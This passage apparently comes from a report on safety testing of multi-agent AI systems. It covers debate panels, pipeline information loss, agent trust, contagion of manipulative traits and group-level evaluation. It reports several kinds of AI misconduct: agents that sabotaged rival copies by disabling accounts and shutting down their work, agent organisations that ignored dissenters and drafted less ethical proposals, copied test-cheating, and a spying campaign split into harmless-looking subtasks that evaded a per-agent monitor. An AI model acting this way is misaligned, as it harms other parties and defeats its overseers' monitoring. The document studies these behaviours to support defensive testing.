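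Discussion can still be worthwhile. *Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) compared three-agent debates with the same agents reconsidering alone. In two of the three models tested, debate was about one percentage point more accurate than a vote among independent agents. But debate produced unanimous wrong answers 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points more often than reconsidering alone did. *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (2026) identifies conditions under which discussion beats voting.

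These results are a reason to record every reviewer's first answer before any discussion, so that a person can look at the cases where the reviewers originally disagreed.

Separate votes give little protection when all the reviewers read the same misleading text. In *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels* (2026), a shared wrong cue could raise a six-model panel's false-alarm rate to 100%. Likewise, five reviewers could vote separately and still all recommend rejection if they each read the slanted housing summary.

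### What to pass to the next stage

A pipeline can lose information even when every stage follows its instructions. Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Decomposition Tax*, measured this loss by running the same pipeline twice. In one version, each stage saw only the previous stage's output, and in the other, it also saw the original problem:

tax = accuracy with the original problem − accuracy without it

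In the main comparisons, hiding the original problem from later stages lowered accuracy by up to 40.5 percentage points. The largest drop was on a set of mathematics problems, where a four-stage pipeline of Gemma 3 12B solved 15% when later stages saw only the previous output and 55.5% when they also saw the problem. The same model solved 79.5% in a single call, so splitting up the work lowered accuracy even when later stages saw the problem. Adding text with the same layout but almost all of the problem's words blanked out did not help, so extra length does not explain the gain from showing the problem.

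Much of the loss came from one instruction. In a three-stage version, one stage had to list the problem's quantities and the question asked. Also telling that stage to keep "every relationship stated between them" cut Gemma's loss from 36.5 points to 7.

When only one handoff lost information, showing the original problem to the stage after that handoff worked better than showing it to the stage before in all seven models tested. For Gemma, showing it only to the later stage recovered 23.5 points of accuracy, compared with 25 when every stage saw it. Showing it only to the earlier stage lowered accuracy by 2.5 points, probably because that stage still passed on a condensed version.

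In the council's pipeline, the equivalent would be to give the planning file to the model that drafts the public notice, so that it could restore any facts missing from the summary. That model might also rely less on the summary's framing, but this is an inference, because Bu and colleagues studied only lost information. They also used open models of at most 24 billion parameters, and the tax was smaller on the one non-mathematical task they could measure cleanly.

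The file may protect less against framing than against omission, because it would add the missing facts but leave the word "overwhelming" in the context. Gong and colleagues' receivers had the evidence they needed and still adopted some of the sender's wrong answers. Leaving out the summary would remove its framing, but the input would be longer and any useful analysis in the summary would be lost. The council could compare these options by repeating the earlier test with two opposite summaries, with and without the file.

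### How much agents should trust each other

Anthropic tested whether Claude models notice an unreliable source. An agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scripted scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and nobody warned the agent that any scout might lie. The reports overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict an honest scout's report. Mythos 5 chose the right route about 85% of the time even when the dishonest scout lied often, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%.

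Another test required agents to trust a lone source. Groups of four chose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts that all four knew favoured the worse option, but individual agents also had facts that should have led the group to the better one. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups of other models 17% to 36% of the time. Random guessing would have been right half the time, so the shared facts misled most groups.

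Making agents more suspicious would help with the lying scout but make it harder for a lone agent with a decisive fact to persuade the others. Suppose an agent gives a weight w, between 0 and 1, to any report that nobody else confirms. It chooses correctly in the two tests if

honest scouts' evidence > w × liar's evidence

w × private evidence > shared evidence

With invented strengths of 2 for the honest scouts and 4 for the liar, w has to be below 0.5. If the private evidence has a strength of 4 and the shared evidence 3, w has to be above 0.75, so no single weight works for both cases.

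Mythos 5 did well on both tests, so an agent can be alert to lies and still listen to a lone dissenter. To do both, it has to judge each source separately, for example by giving less weight to a scout that others have contradicted. Anthropic notes that people have institutions for this, such as reputations and courts, which agents mostly lack. Developers could give agents each source's record of accuracy. Batra and colleagues found that a stated track record influenced models more than a professional title did, though a false record would presumably influence them too.

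Defences against malicious messages involve a similar trade-off. Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, simulated teams in which an attacker used one agent to corrupt the others. They tried two defences, general safety instructions and "vaccination", which gives agents false memories of having handled malicious messages safely. Both reduced the spread of malicious instructions but tended to make agents less able to work together. Tests of any such defence, including the warnings against self-spreading ideas, should therefore check that agents still accept legitimate requests.

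### Reminding agents of their own traits

Another approach is to reinforce an agent's original character. Chang, Luss and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits*, had models play more than 3,500 three-player games in which each player could cooperate with the others or exploit them. Before and after each game, the researchers asked the models yes/no questions covering 12 traits. They tracked a player whose system prompt described it only as "a competitive game player". Either both of its opponents had the same prompt, or one was malicious and the other benevolent.

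The researchers then tried two remedies in the games with a malicious player. One repeated the system prompt before each of the player's turns. The other also added statements that matched the strongest traits the model had shown before the game, such as "It is important to treat people with kindness." The table shows the percentage-point change in answers expressing Machiavellianism, a willingness to manipulate others.

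| Model | Same prompt for all | With a malicious player | Prompt repeated | Prompt and traits repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | +14 | +25 | +38 | −2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | −9 | −8 | +7 | −19 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0 | +1 | +2 | +1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +6 | +36 | +45 | +4 |

The difference between the first two columns is an estimate of contagion. It is 30 points for Llama, 11 for DeepSeek, and close to zero for the other two models.

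Repeating the system prompt made matters worse in three of the models. Chang and colleagues argue that this happened because a model's cooperative traits are not in its system prompt, so repeating the prompt doesn't reinforce them. This prompt also stressed competition, and one that asked for honesty might have worked better. Adding the trait statements did better than repeating the prompt alone in 33 of the 40 cases compared.

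The result is weaker evidence about conduct. The added statements came from the same collection as the test questions, so the models may partly have been agreeing with text they had just read. They also answered with the game still in context, so it is unclear whether the drift or the remedy would last. A method that strengthens a model's existing traits would also be of little use if those traits were bad.

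### Whether safe agents make a safe group

Hammond and colleagues warned in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) that groups of agents could develop dangerous capabilities or goals that no single member has. Anderson argues that recent incidents support this warning. In one, hackers used Claude to divide a spying campaign into subtasks that looked harmless, then had other Claude agents carry them out. A monitor that checks each agent separately can miss the overall plan.

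Anthropic researchers found a similar problem in groups of agents that nobody was trying to misuse. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with organisations of agents running on the same model, using 12 tasks. Ten were consulting projects based on cases where US regulators had accused companies of breaking the law. The other two were recommending news from a collection that included false stories and deciding which hospital patients to treat for sepsis on a limited budget.

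With Claude Opus 4.1, the organisations served the business goal better than single agents did but scored lower on ethics. Single agents refused more of the consulting tasks, but this explained only about a fifth of the ethics gap on those tasks. Human raters who did not know which proposals came from organisations also judged the organisations' proposals less ethical.

The transcripts suggest how this happened. Agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, did not consider the ethics of the whole proposal. Some agents objected, but others ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them. The organisation could therefore behave worse without any agent persuading another to do wrong, and a search for text spreading between agents would have found nothing.

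The next table shows how much the ethics score, on a scale from 0 to 1, changed when an organisation replaced a single agent.

| Task | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consulting | −0.48 | −0.05 |
| News recommendations | −0.14 | −0.14 |
| Sepsis treatment | −0.15 | −0.01 |

The newer model nearly closed the ethical gap between single agents and organisations in two of the three settings. In the news task, it made both more ethical by the same amount, so the gap remained. Shen and colleagues found no consistent gap in two GPT models. Safety in single agents can therefore carry over to a group, but developers can't assume it will.

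Harmless instructions can also conflict. Anthropic asked three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different language and without knowing about the others. The agents soon began sabotaging each other, for instance by disabling accounts and writing scripts that repeatedly shut down a competitor's work. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, while most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or without a settlement.

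Anderson reads the *Mind Viruses* results as showing that current forms of spread are easy to limit, but adds that ideas likely to spread among real agents may be hard to simulate. This reading is reasonable for texts that ask agents to pass them on, which a short warning usually stopped. It is weaker for copied cheating, because warnings did much less once the grader had accepted the cheat. It doesn't apply to the consulting organisations or the competing programmers, where the problems came from how people had divided the work.

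### Testing the whole group

According to Anderson, hardly any of the safety reports that companies publish with new models included tests of groups as of August 2026. The experiments above suggest what such a test would need. It would give the same task to a single agent and to the group:

group effect = rate of misconduct in the group − rate for the same model alone

The single agent should have as many turns and as much computing power as the group. Otherwise, any difference between their results could come from extra work rather than from contact between agents. A further test, in which an agent that misbehaves replaces one member, would then measure contagion within the group.

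The group should also receive the summaries, shared records and reviewers' comments that it would have in actual use. *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels* recommends this for panels, and also recommends reporting both the individual reviewers' errors and the panel's. Unanimous errors should be counted separately, because a system that asks for human help only when its agents disagree would miss all of them.

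Such tests take a lot of computation because agents that influence one another are not independent observations. Ten runs with 25 agents each give ten observations of how a group behaves, not 250. Smaller groups would take less computation, but group size can change the outcome, as it did in the naming game, so at least some runs would have to use as many agents as the finished system.
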